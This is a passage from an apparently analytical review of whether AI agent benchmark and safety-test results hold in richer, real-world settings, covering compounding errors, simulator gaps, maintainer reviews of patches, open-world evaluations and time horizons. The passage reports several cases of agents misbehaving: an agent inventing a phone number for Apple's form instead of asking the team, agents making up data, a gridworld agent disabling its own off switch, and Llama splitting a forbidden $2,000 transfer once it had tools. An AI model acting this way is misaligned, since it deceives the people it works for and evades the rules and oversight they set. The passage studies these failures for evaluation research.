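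The results for long tasks depend heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose an assistant is 100% reliable per step on half of its tasks and 98% reliable on the other half. Its average per-step reliability is still 99%, and it finishes 83% of 20-step tasks, almost the same as in the table. But it finishes 51% of 200-step tasks instead of 13%. A developer who runs only 20-step tasks would struggle to tell the two kinds of assistant apart.

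Errors can also cause further errors, which makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts. Xu and colleagues examined all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the original task but failed the altered one. In 13 of them, it accepted a wrong value and used it in its later work. In 27, it never mentioned that anything might be wrong. Because these are all failed runs, they don't show how often the model catches such problems.

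*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), which introduced the software tasks that Xu and colleagues used, reports that most models succeeded less often when they made more tool-call errors. Harder tasks could have caused both the errors and the failures.

### Noticing and repairing errors

Most mistakes in office work can be put right if someone notices them in time. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting harm, the chance of finishing becomes

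[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ.

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, repairing half of all errors raises the chance of completing a 200-step task from 13% to 37%. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 82%, the same as for a 20-step task without repair.

How often agents recover depends on whether they can see that something went wrong. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, ran nine models on 400 tasks, first with working tools and then with four kinds of failure. Some failures were open, such as a "not found" error. Others were silent, such as a normal-looking reply that gave a negative number of items in stock. Either kind could be temporary or permanent. With a prompt that warned about tool failures, the average recovery rates were:

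| | Temporary failure | Permanent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Open error | 81% | 38% |
| Silent wrong output | 28% | 18% |

For a permanent failure, recovery meant switching to another tool or, if there was none, stopping. The tools caused these failures, not the agent. But if the office assistant repaired its own errors at the rates for temporary failures, it would finish 68% of 200-step tasks when its errors produced an error message, and 24% when they didn't. A sandbox that rejects every bad input will therefore overstate how well an agent does in an account that accepts some of them without an error message.

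Performance fell partly because agents assumed that their tools worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when no tools failed and 49% when tools failed temporarily with visible errors. Warning it in the prompt that tools might fail raised the 49% to 75.5%. Warnings helped less with silent errors. When these were temporary, its success rate rose from about 6% to 28%.

Zhu and colleagues also found that, across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with about 18 more points of success when tools worked, but only 5 more points of recovery when they failed. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but if the pattern holds, performance will rise faster with model size in tests where tools work than in environments where they fail.

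### How errors in a simulator add up

Even an agent that makes no mistakes can score differently in reality than in simulation, because the simulator may respond wrongly to its actions. Da and colleagues describe this as a difference between the simulated and real transition probabilities. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning theory, gives an upper bound on how much this difference can change the score.

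The lemma applies when the same policy acts in two environments with the same states, actions and starting conditions. Suppose that for every state and action, the probability of any event at the next step differs by at most ε between the environments. Suppose also that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and differs by at most δ. If V_s(π) and V_r(π) are the expected total rewards in the test and target environments over H steps, then

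|V_s(π) − V_r(π)| ≤ Hδ + εH(H − 1)/2.

The last term comes from comparing a simulated run with a real run that stays identical to it until the simulator first gives a wrong response. The chance of a wrong response is at most ε per step, so the runs have separated after t steps with probability at most tε. Once they separate, their rewards may differ by up to 1 at each step. Adding 0, ε, 2ε and so on up to (H − 1)ε gives the last term, so doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples it.

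Most agent tests give a single pass or fail at the end. The gap in pass rates is then at most the chance that the runs separate, which is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ. With an ε of 1%, the pass rate could be off by up to 18 points over 20 steps and 87 points over 200.

The actual value can be lower than this upper limit, because many wrong responses don't change the outcome and some help the agent. If the agent sees only part of the state, ε also has to cover differences in what the agent observes.

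The lemma's most restrictive condition is that both environments have the same states. An inbox with 50,000 messages can be in states that an inbox with 500 can't, so the lemma doesn't apply to moving from one to the other. It does apply to a full-size copy of the live account with slightly inaccurate tools.

### Training on what the test measures

To grade a task automatically, a developer needs a program that can set up the task, let an agent attempt it, and check the result. Reinforcement learning needs the same kind of program, so a task specified precisely enough to grade automatically is also specified precisely enough to train on. That training may raise the agent's score without improving its performance equally on other tasks.

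Choosing the best of several versions can inflate a score, even without training. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of an assistant on 100 tasks each, and every version has a true success rate of 60%. If their results vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 69% on average. On new tasks, that version will average 60%.

Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence on training, because their comparison includes models that other researchers had trained on separate tool-use tasks, with rewards for the right tool name and values. This training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on unaltered tasks from 57.3% to 70.4%, a gain of 13.1 points, but the gain on altered tasks was 6.5 points. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 11.0 points on unaltered tasks and 4.9 on altered ones. So about half of the improvement carried over, although the margins of error on the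 unaltered scores are 6 to 7 points.

The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on altered tasks instead. It scored 64.3% on unaltered tasks, almost the same as the 63.8% for the version trained on them. On altered tasks it scored 46.3%, compared with 40.4% for the other version. Testing only on unaltered tasks would have missed this difference. The model trained on altered tasks also coped better with error messages, which its training had not included, mainly because it gave up less often.

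If tuning is the cause, the gap should be largest for the agents that developers have tuned most. New tasks in the same sandbox will expose lucky selection and memorized answers, but not an agent that exploits a flaw in the sandbox, like the robots that learned to slide along simulated walls, because the new tasks have the same flaw.

### Complications that cause failure together

Suppose the refund tool in the live account sometimes times out after sending the money. If the tool ignores repeated requests for the same refund, the assistant can safely try again. If the tool lacks this safeguard but never times out, the assistant has no reason to try again. But if the tool times out and also lacks the safeguard, Ortiz may get her refund twice, and the mistake would come from the same persistence that helped agents in Zhou and colleagues' test.

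To measure such an interaction, a developer has to test all four combinations. The success rates here are invented:

| | No timeouts | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool ignores repeats | 90% | 88% |
| Tool accepts repeats | 90% | 55% |

Timeouts alone lower the success rate by 2 points and the missing safeguard alone has no effect, so the rate with both would be 88% if the effects added together. The actual rate is 55%, an interaction of −33 points.

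The number of runs needed to test for interactions grows quickly. The 22 kinds of change in *AgentRobustBench* form 231 pairs, and testing every pair on 199 tasks would take about 46,000 runs per model. Xu and colleagues changed only one thing at a time and left combinations for later work. Liu and colleagues say that one of the most important open challenges for benchmarks is to reproduce how problems occur together in reality, such as noisy input with delayed responses.

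By contrast, one of the few experiments to test two changes both separately and together found that their combined damage was less than the sum of their separate effects. Luo and colleagues translated requests and also reworded them. Rewording caused many more errors in English but few additional ones in fully translated requests, where language mismatches already accounted for most failures. So a developer can't assume that complications always multiply each other's harm, and there is little direct evidence on how often they do.

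### How richness can help

A richer environment may offer more ways to succeed. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of routes to each goal and found that success first rose with complexity, then fell. Agents did worse on simpler tasks with only one route, because a single failure could block it. They did best when a broken tool had a direct substitute, and worse again when the tasks had more branches and longer chains of steps.

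Agents can also do better with more tools. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues with over 300 tools, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 55% of the time when its prompt described all of them. When the scaffold selected the 30 tools that seemed most relevant to the request, it succeeded 13% of the time. Letting the agent search for tools as it worked raised this to 37%. The shorter lists probably left out tools that the agent needed for intermediate steps, such as unblocking a contact before sending a message.

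A live account also contains facts that can settle an unclear request. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) told an agent to explore before acting and added a second agent to check every proposed change. The checker could look up missing facts and point out information the first agent had overlooked. On the harder tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 42.0% to 62.6%.

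An agent that doesn't check its surroundings gains little from a richer environment. The environment was the same in both conditions, so the useful information was available even without the additions. In 11 of 30 failed runs without the additions, the agent never obtained the information it needed, and in another 10 it obtained the information but didn't use it.

The sandbox may thus understate what a careful assistant can do, because an assistant that would have asked a colleague about Ortiz's refund has to guess if the sandbox contains no colleagues. A strict grader can also hide an agent's ability to recover from mistakes. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, some runs reached the right final state after the agent corrected its own mistake, but the grader failed them because they contained more changes than the reference solution.

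### Gradual decline or a threshold

Accumulated errors should lower success gradually as tasks get longer. Compaction, the shortening of an agent's record that Yue blamed for the deleted mail, should instead have no effect until the record reaches the model's input limit. The two mechanisms could produce these invented success rates:

| Messages in inbox | Gradual decline | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
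| 500 | 90% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 70% | 90% |
| 50,000 | 50% | 50% |

A developer who tested only the smallest and largest inboxes would get the same two numbers in both cases. To distinguish the cases, they could run 100 independent tests at the middle size, where the standard error would be less than 5 points, small enough to tell 70% from 90%. Finding the threshold would take further tests on inboxes of between 5,000 and 50,000 messages.

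Real results may fit neither pattern. *SEATauBench* (2026) tested customer-service agents with tool descriptions in one to five languages. The average success rate fell from 0.68 with English alone to 0.55 with all five languages. Most of the drop came with the first added language, and the rate changed little after that. A straight line through the two endpoints would have overstated how well agents did with two languages.

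Limits on time or computation can also create thresholds. In Xu and colleagues' study, altered inputs raised the average number of tokens (pieces of text) that Hunyuan-3-High used in a successful run by 73% but barely changed the median, because a few runs became extremely long. Under a tighter limit, those runs would have counted as failures.

Average success can also decline gradually even though each request fails abruptly, if some requests trigger compaction at 5,000 messages and others at 20,000 or 40,000. The developer therefore needs to follow the same requests across inbox sizes and log when compaction happens. A more direct check is to double the model's input limit and rerun the requests on the same inboxes. If compaction causes the failures, they should now begin at larger inbox sizes. If accumulated errors cause them, the higher limit should make little difference, and success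 should still fall with the number of steps.

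## Do capability scores from benchmarks hold in real work?

Experiments that change one feature at a time help explain why scores fall, but in real work many features change at once. Studies of real work rarely test the same agents on the same jobs in both simple and complex settings, using the same standard. In software, researchers have mostly had different judges score the same agent output. In commerce and on the web, studies keep the job roughly the same but change almost everything around it.

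### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent writes a patch, and the benchmark runs automated tests on it. In a live project, a maintainer also reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the codebase.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to make that decision for 296 patches covering 95 problems. Five models wrote the patches, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

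Maintainers don't always agree with past merge decisions, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the share of patches that passed the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%.

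Some of the rejected patches ignored the project's style, while others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the problem. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches, and it expects better instructions to fix many of the problems.

Both comparisons used the same patches, so a more complex environment can't explain the gap. Only the standard for judging the patches changed, which makes this a problem of construct validity. The standard can also affect which model looks best. GPT-5 had 61 patches that passed the tests, about as many as Claude Opus 4 (60) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63), but METR found its code quality substantially weaker.

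METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier audit of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the tests in 38% of runs (±19 points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed the tests, and judged none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

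The reviewers estimated that fixing a patch that had passed the tests would take 26 minutes on average. So an agent's work can save time even when it is unacceptable as it stands, if checking it doesn't take too long.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that also works. METR looked for such cases by showing maintainers 31 patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of the 27 problems. At least in this sample, the tests were too lenient far more often than they were too strict.

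Even if a maintainer would merge an agent's patch, that doesn't prove the agent makes the maintainer faster. In an experiment from early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. METR began another experiment with newer tools that August. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some work without AI. Developers who rely on AI most may gain the most from it, so leaving them out probably makes the measured benefit too small. METR also had trouble measuring how much time developers spent on a task when they ran several agents at once.

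### FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0

Maintainers can also put their standards into a benchmark. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had more than 20 maintainers write tasks and grading criteria based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Automated checks test whether the code works and whether the agent changed more than it needed to, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

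In one task, the agent had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of a long warning through it and printed the remaining lines directly. The patch failed because a later change to the function could send parts of one message to different places. An ordinary test of the output would have missed this problem because the output was correct.

FrontierCode 2.0, from October 2026, has larger tasks than version 1.1. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, in codebases that are 25% larger. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives these scores for eight models:

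| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The absolute scores did not transfer. They dropped by 20 points on average, and subtracting 20 from every score would still have been wrong by about 10 points for each of the top two models. The ranking held up much better, with 24 of the 28 pairs of models staying in the same order. Three of the four reversals involve SWE-2, which fell from third place to sixth. Robotics researchers evaluate simulators by correlation and mean maximum rank violation, which are 0.94 and 0.019 here. Both would be good results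 for a simulator.

The larger tasks also separated the models more, widening the gap between the best and worst scores from 10.7 points to 27.8. Small differences in reliability may add up over longer tasks, but the grading may also have contributed. The new version has 43% more essential criteria, and a patch that fails any of them gets no points. The two versions rank the models similarly, but both are benchmarks, so this agreement doesn't show how well either would predict the decisions of a maintainer who reads the patches.

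### Customers, websites and a shop

The closest comparison for customer service is still by Zhou and colleagues, who found that simulated customers inflated the agent's score by up to 14.2 points. They tested only one agent, so their study provides no evidence about how agents rank.

Live websites add obstacles that have little to do with the task. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that scores on web benchmarks depend partly on how often an agent runs into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. An agent that could have booked a flight may fail at the puzzle, and an agent that has only used copies of websites may never have seen a CAPTCHA.

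Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group, gave agents three real tasks from Ho's job. Kapoor and colleagues report that the agents partly succeeded at rebuilding an interactive web page and at moving an article to the publishing platform Substack, but that they also made up data and failed at basic on-screen operations. The tasks had no matching sandbox test, so we can't tell from these results how much of the difficulty came from using live websites.

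The comparison is even less exact for commerce. Vending-Bench, a benchmark by Andon Labs, scores an agent on how much money it makes running a simulated vending machine. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small automated shop in Anthropic's office, with real stock, money and customers.

The essay version by Kapoor and colleagues describes three phases of the project. In the first, the agent ran the shop for several weeks and lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. In the second, with newer models and more locations, it made a profit every week, but *Wall Street Journal* journalists manipulated it into giving away all its products. In the third, Andon Labs gave an agent a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, where the agent chooses the products and hires people.

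Project Vend shows how a good average can hide a serious weakness. The shop was profitable in ordinary weeks but had little protection against a customer who set out to deceive it. A simulation would reveal this weakness only if its designers had included such customers. Project Vend doesn't show whether a Vending-Bench score transfers to real work, because the two businesses had different conditions and no shared score.

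### An iPhone app for $1,000

Kapoor and colleagues call experiments like Project Vend open-world evaluations. In these, an agent attempts a long, real task once or a few times, and researchers study in detail what it does. The team started a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run them regularly.

In CRUX's first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks already test programming, so the team was more interested in the rest of the process, which includes security certificates, a privacy policy, and Apple's forms and review. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, the software that deleted Yue's mail, and gave it a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setting this up took about eight hours and $50 in model costs. The team also did two practice runs that stopped before the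 submission to Apple.

The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in the forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later, and it became publicly available.

People had to step in five times, and only one of these interventions was avoidable. In that case, the agent lost track of where it had stored its login details and asked for help. After a hint, it found an access key it had saved earlier and continued. The other four interventions resulted from a crash of OpenClaw, Apple's block on automated clicks in security prompts, and the human approval required before release. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that not blaming the agent for the crash was a judgment call, since a company using OpenClaw would have to deal with its crashes too.

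The experiment cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had made a decision. The team had told it to check every 5 minutes instead of the usual 30, which raised the cost. Partway through, the agent began handing the checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes, without anyone asking it to. This cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At $35 an hour, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400.

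According to the logs, the agent also made up a phone number for Apple's form, using a range reserved for fiction, instead of asking the team for a real one. Nobody noticed this during the run. The team had told the agent that this was an evaluation and that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number.

Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch did nothing and its picture in the App Store had visible formatting errors. A simple automated test would have caught the broken switch. Real-world acceptance is therefore not always a stricter standard than an automated test, although the software maintainers did reject patches that had passed their tests.

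The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing its results because the same process could produce large numbers of apps. The setup costs would do little to discourage a spammer, who would pay them only once.

### Why benchmarks can be wrong in both directions

Kapoor and colleagues use this experiment to argue more broadly that benchmarks can overstate and understate ability at the same time. Scores can be too high because developers optimize for the tests and because benchmarks leave out many of the complications of real work.

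Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents build a C compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, at a cost of about $20,000. It passed 99% of a demanding standard test suite and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system. But the programs it produced were less efficient than those from GCC, a widely used compiler, even with GCC's optimizations turned off. The test score also did not reflect how hard the compiler would be to maintain. Once it reached around 100,000 lines of code, fixing one bug tended to break something else.

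Benchmarks can understate ability because their budgets are spread across hundreds of tasks, leaving little for each one. Nobody could run a $20,000 experiment on every task in a large benchmark. A benchmark also usually has no one to help when an agent gets stuck on something irrelevant. If the App Store experiment had been fully automatic, its designers would have had to remove Apple's security prompts or count getting stuck on them as a failure of the agent.

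Another reason is that benchmarks mostly measure average performance, while Kapoor and colleagues want to know the best an agent can do with enough money and some help. They argue that this gives companies and governments early warning, because things agents can do today only under favorable conditions may soon be common. This is a reasonable goal, but it means the two kinds of results measure different things. An agent that averages 40% on a benchmark will also sometimes succeed on a similar task when people are watching closely, so one assisted success doesn't contradict the benchmark score.

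The team proposes five dimensions for classifying an evaluation. The table applies them to τ-bench, the customer-service test, and to the iPhone app.

| Dimension | τ-bench | iPhone app |
|---|---|---|
| Openness: are the people and services real? | No | Yes |
| Complexity and duration | One conversation | 45 minutes of work, ten days of waiting |
| Number of tasks | 165 | 1 |
| Human help during the run | None | Five times |
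| Method of evaluation | Automatic pass or fail | Detailed study of the logs |

The classification doesn't depend on any single dimension. Kapoor and colleagues count Carlini's compiler as an open-world evaluation even though the agents worked in a sandbox, because building it was one long task that people studied closely. How researchers run a test can also affect where it falls on the scale. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long office tasks, for experts to grade by hand, but many published results come from a version graded by a language model.

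Only the first two dimensions describe the environment. The others describe how researchers run and judge the test, so moving from a benchmark to an open-world evaluation changes both the environment and the method. If the results differ, the change in method may explain the difference as much as the richer environment does.

### What one run can show

The iPhone app shows that this agent could get a simple app into the App Store with some help, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. One success on the first attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, at 95% confidence.

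Single runs are also a poor way to rank agents. Suppose one agent succeeds 70% of the time and another 50%, and each tries the task once. Half the time they will get the same result. Only the stronger agent will succeed 35% of the time, and only the weaker one 15% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, and say that open-world evaluations can't rank models cleanly.

Repeating the experiment later wouldn't fully solve the problem, because Apple may change its process and a new agent might find the team's published account of how the first one succeeded. Apple raised no serious objections to the app, so the experiment didn't test how the agent would respond to a rejection.

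Detailed logs make up for some of this. They showed the invented phone number and the agent's cost savings, which a pass rate would not. But the logs of a long run can be enormous, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that they may have missed other important behavior. They recommend publishing the logs so others can examine them, and having a second agent watch for problems during the run. They also want evaluators to state beforehand what a success would prove, record every human intervention and report costs.

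### Time horizons for different kinds of work

An agent's time horizon is how long humans take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR first measured time horizons mostly on software and research tasks. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimates them for other kinds of work, using published results from nine benchmarks and, for self-driving, data on Tesla cars.

In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter. An agent that could handle a 90-minute programming task might therefore struggle with a two-minute point-and-click task. The estimates are rough. Where a benchmark reported only an overall score, METR had to assume that success fell with task length as steeply as it did in software.

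These differences between domains may have causes other than the complexity of the environment. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined. A bigger environment isn't always much harder, either. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a drop of about 14 points for videos at least 15 times as long.

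In January 2026, METR published a list of the limits of time horizons. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for four hours, since agents usually finish tasks much faster than people. Nor does it mean that a company can hand over every task shorter than four hours, because some are only worth automating if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR's tasks also required little background knowledge and no collaboration with people.

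METR's time-horizon measurements are imprecise. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. By May 2026, METR's tasks could no longer produce reliable estimates above 16 hours, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

An agent with a 50% success rate can also succeed half the time on every task, or always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could safely delegate the first third if it could identify those tasks in advance. Otherwise, it would have to check everything.

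In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI asks why people still write their own email if models can do hour-long tasks, and answers that an email often depends on facts the model doesn't have, such as what two people discussed in person or whether someone wants a job. A sandbox for the office assistant usually contains everything needed to answer each message, because its designers had to make the tasks solvable, but in a real account some of the necessary facts were never written down.

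Epoch AI also calculates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. The best model of early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Extending the same curve to 99% gives less than a minute. METR cautions that its tests can't measure horizons at 99%, because that would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths. The 99% figure is therefore a guess, though a much shorter horizon at high reliability is plausible.

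### Do trends transfer better than levels?

METR responds to these problems by arguing that the rate of improvement matters more than any single time horizon. Its tasks range from seconds to many hours, so moderate errors in measuring their length have little effect on the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every six or seven months. Epoch AI also considers the doubling time more informative than the current horizon.

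This trend can help predict real work only if it also appears there, and some evidence suggests it might. Horizons for computer use were far shorter than those for software but grew at similar rates, which put them about two years behind. Kwa and colleagues also found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones but improved about as fast on both. But these were all benchmark tasks, and METR says it doesn't know whether real work differs from benchmarks by a constant factor or in how fast agents improve at it.

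The two possibilities lead to very different forecasts. Suppose an agent's horizon is 50 times shorter in a real office than on a benchmark, and the benchmark horizon doubles every four months. If the office horizon doubles just as fast, it will stay about 50 times shorter, trailing the benchmark by just under two years. If it doubles every eight months, it will be 400 times shorter after two years.

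The merge decisions are a partial test. In METR's audit of 296 patches, the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5, which METR calls weak evidence. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the pass rate.

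Growth in percentage points can also be slower even when the trend transfers. The oldest model had 30 patches that passed the tests, and the newest had 63. If maintainers had always accepted 60% of the passing patches, the number accepted would have risen from 18 to about 38, a gain of 20 compared with 33 for passing patches. A company that knew the acceptance rate could still use the test trend for planning.

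Other trends look less favorable. METR used data from outside benchmarks in one case, Tesla's self-driving, and found that the horizon doubled only about every 20 months. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their average accuracy. METR also warns that developers tend to build benchmarks around tasks that models are likely to master within a year or two, which could make progress look faster than it is on other tasks.

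*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results compare current levels of ability, so repeated measurements are needed to tell whether judgment is improving as fast as coding.

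The table below lists the comparisons relevant to whether benchmark scores hold in real work. A dash means the comparison provides no evidence. None of the pairs differs only in complexity, and in METR's two audits only the judge changed.

| Comparison | Level | Ranking | Trend | Differences other than complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and staff review, 2025 (METR) | No: 38% passed, none of 15 reviewed was mergeable | – | – | Standard of judgment |
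| Tests and maintainers, 2026 (METR) | No: tests 24 points higher | Unclear | Possibly slower | Standard of judgment |
| FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0 (Cognition) | No: 9 to 27 points lower | Mostly: 24 of 28 pairs | – | Tasks and criteria; both are benchmarks |
| Simulated and human customers (Zhou and colleagues) | No: up to 14 points lower with people | – | – | People acted out written instructions |
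| Vending-Bench and Project Vend | – | – | – | Business, customers and scoring |
| Cleaner and messier tasks (Kwa and colleagues) | No: lower on messier tasks | – | Yes, within the tested range | Tasks |
| Software and computer use (METR) | No: horizons 40 to 100 times shorter | – | Roughly | Skills; both use benchmarks |
| Software and self-driving (METR) | – | – | No: slower | Skills and method of measurement |
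| Coding and judgment tasks (Newsroom America) | No: weaker on judgment | – | – | Tasks and grading |

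## Do safety results from simple tests hold in richer environments?

Some safety tests are far simpler than an office sandbox. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) put learning agents on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells, moving only up, down, left or right. An agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, while a second score that the agent can't see also counts safety. In one grid, the quickest route pushes a box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) reports that both agents tested, A2C and Rainbow, took irreversible actions in this grid. A2C also learned to press a button that disabled its own off switch. The designers called the grids "minimal safety checks" because an algorithm that is unsafe in a grid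 is also unlikely to be safe in the real world. They did not claim that an agent that passes in a grid will be safe elsewhere.

One way to test this claim is to pair each grid with a richer version of the same problem, as *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) does for five of the grids with realistic tasks such as moving a database or handling support tickets. Most of the evidence about language-model agents comes from other experiments, which add tools, scaffolds, longer tasks or more agents.

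### Refusing in words and acting with tools

Many safety tests look only at what a model writes. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) checked whether the results hold when the model can act. They gave two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, requests to transfer money in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum into several transfers. Each model received every request once with no tools, once with a tool that carried out forbidden transfers, and once with a tool that blocked them. The 250 requests, 50 of each of five types, produced 1,500 runs.

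| Type of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous: calls the transfer an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Complex: requires arithmetic first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Authority: claims special permission | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency: describes high stakes | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

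Llama never broke the rules when it could only reply in text, but it broke them in 12% to 85% of runs when it had tools. One request was for a $2,000 transfer, described as an internal correction. The model replied that the amount was over the limit when it had no tools, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had a working one.

The ranking didn't transfer either. A developer who tested only text would have preferred Llama, but with tools Mistral had the lower violation rate for four of the five types of request. (The paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant in text, which the results contradict for Mistral.)

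However, the condition with tools counts attempted or completed transfers as violations, while the condition without tools counts advice that breaks the rules. A model may also be more likely to refuse when it has no way to transfer money.

Yu and colleagues also separate attempted violations from completed ones. When Llama received complex requests, they report an attempt rate of 82% and a completion rate of 41%, and conclude that guardrails concealed about half of the unsafe behavior. That proportion may simply reflect the test design, because the bank blocked every forbidden transfer in half of the 100 runs with tools. If Llama tried equally often in both halves, half of its attempts would succeed, and the completion rate without the guardrail would be about 82%.

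These results come from one financial task, with requests designed to stress-test the rules, and from two models that were old by 2026. The rates could be very different for newer models or other kinds of work.

### The same questions in three scaffolds

A scaffold can change what a model reads as well as what it can do. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

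One scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. Another has several agents work on the answer. Each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin Gringras chose in advance for treating two conditions as equivalent. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate workers and combines the replies. It lowered the share by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

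Part of this drop may come from the question format. Map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question. The options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in at most five inputs at any one worker position. The workers therefore answered as if the question were open-ended, and a final step turned their replies into one of the options.

In a separate experiment, Gringras asked the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The open-ended format raised the share of safe answers by 4.8 points for bias and 19.6 points for sycophancy. Some of this difference may be due to scoring, since a language model judged the open-ended answers while a program extracted the multiple-choice ones. When the format stayed the same and every worker saw the whole question, the scaffold made almost no difference. For multiple-choice questions, 772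 of 1,100 answers were safe or correct both with and without it.

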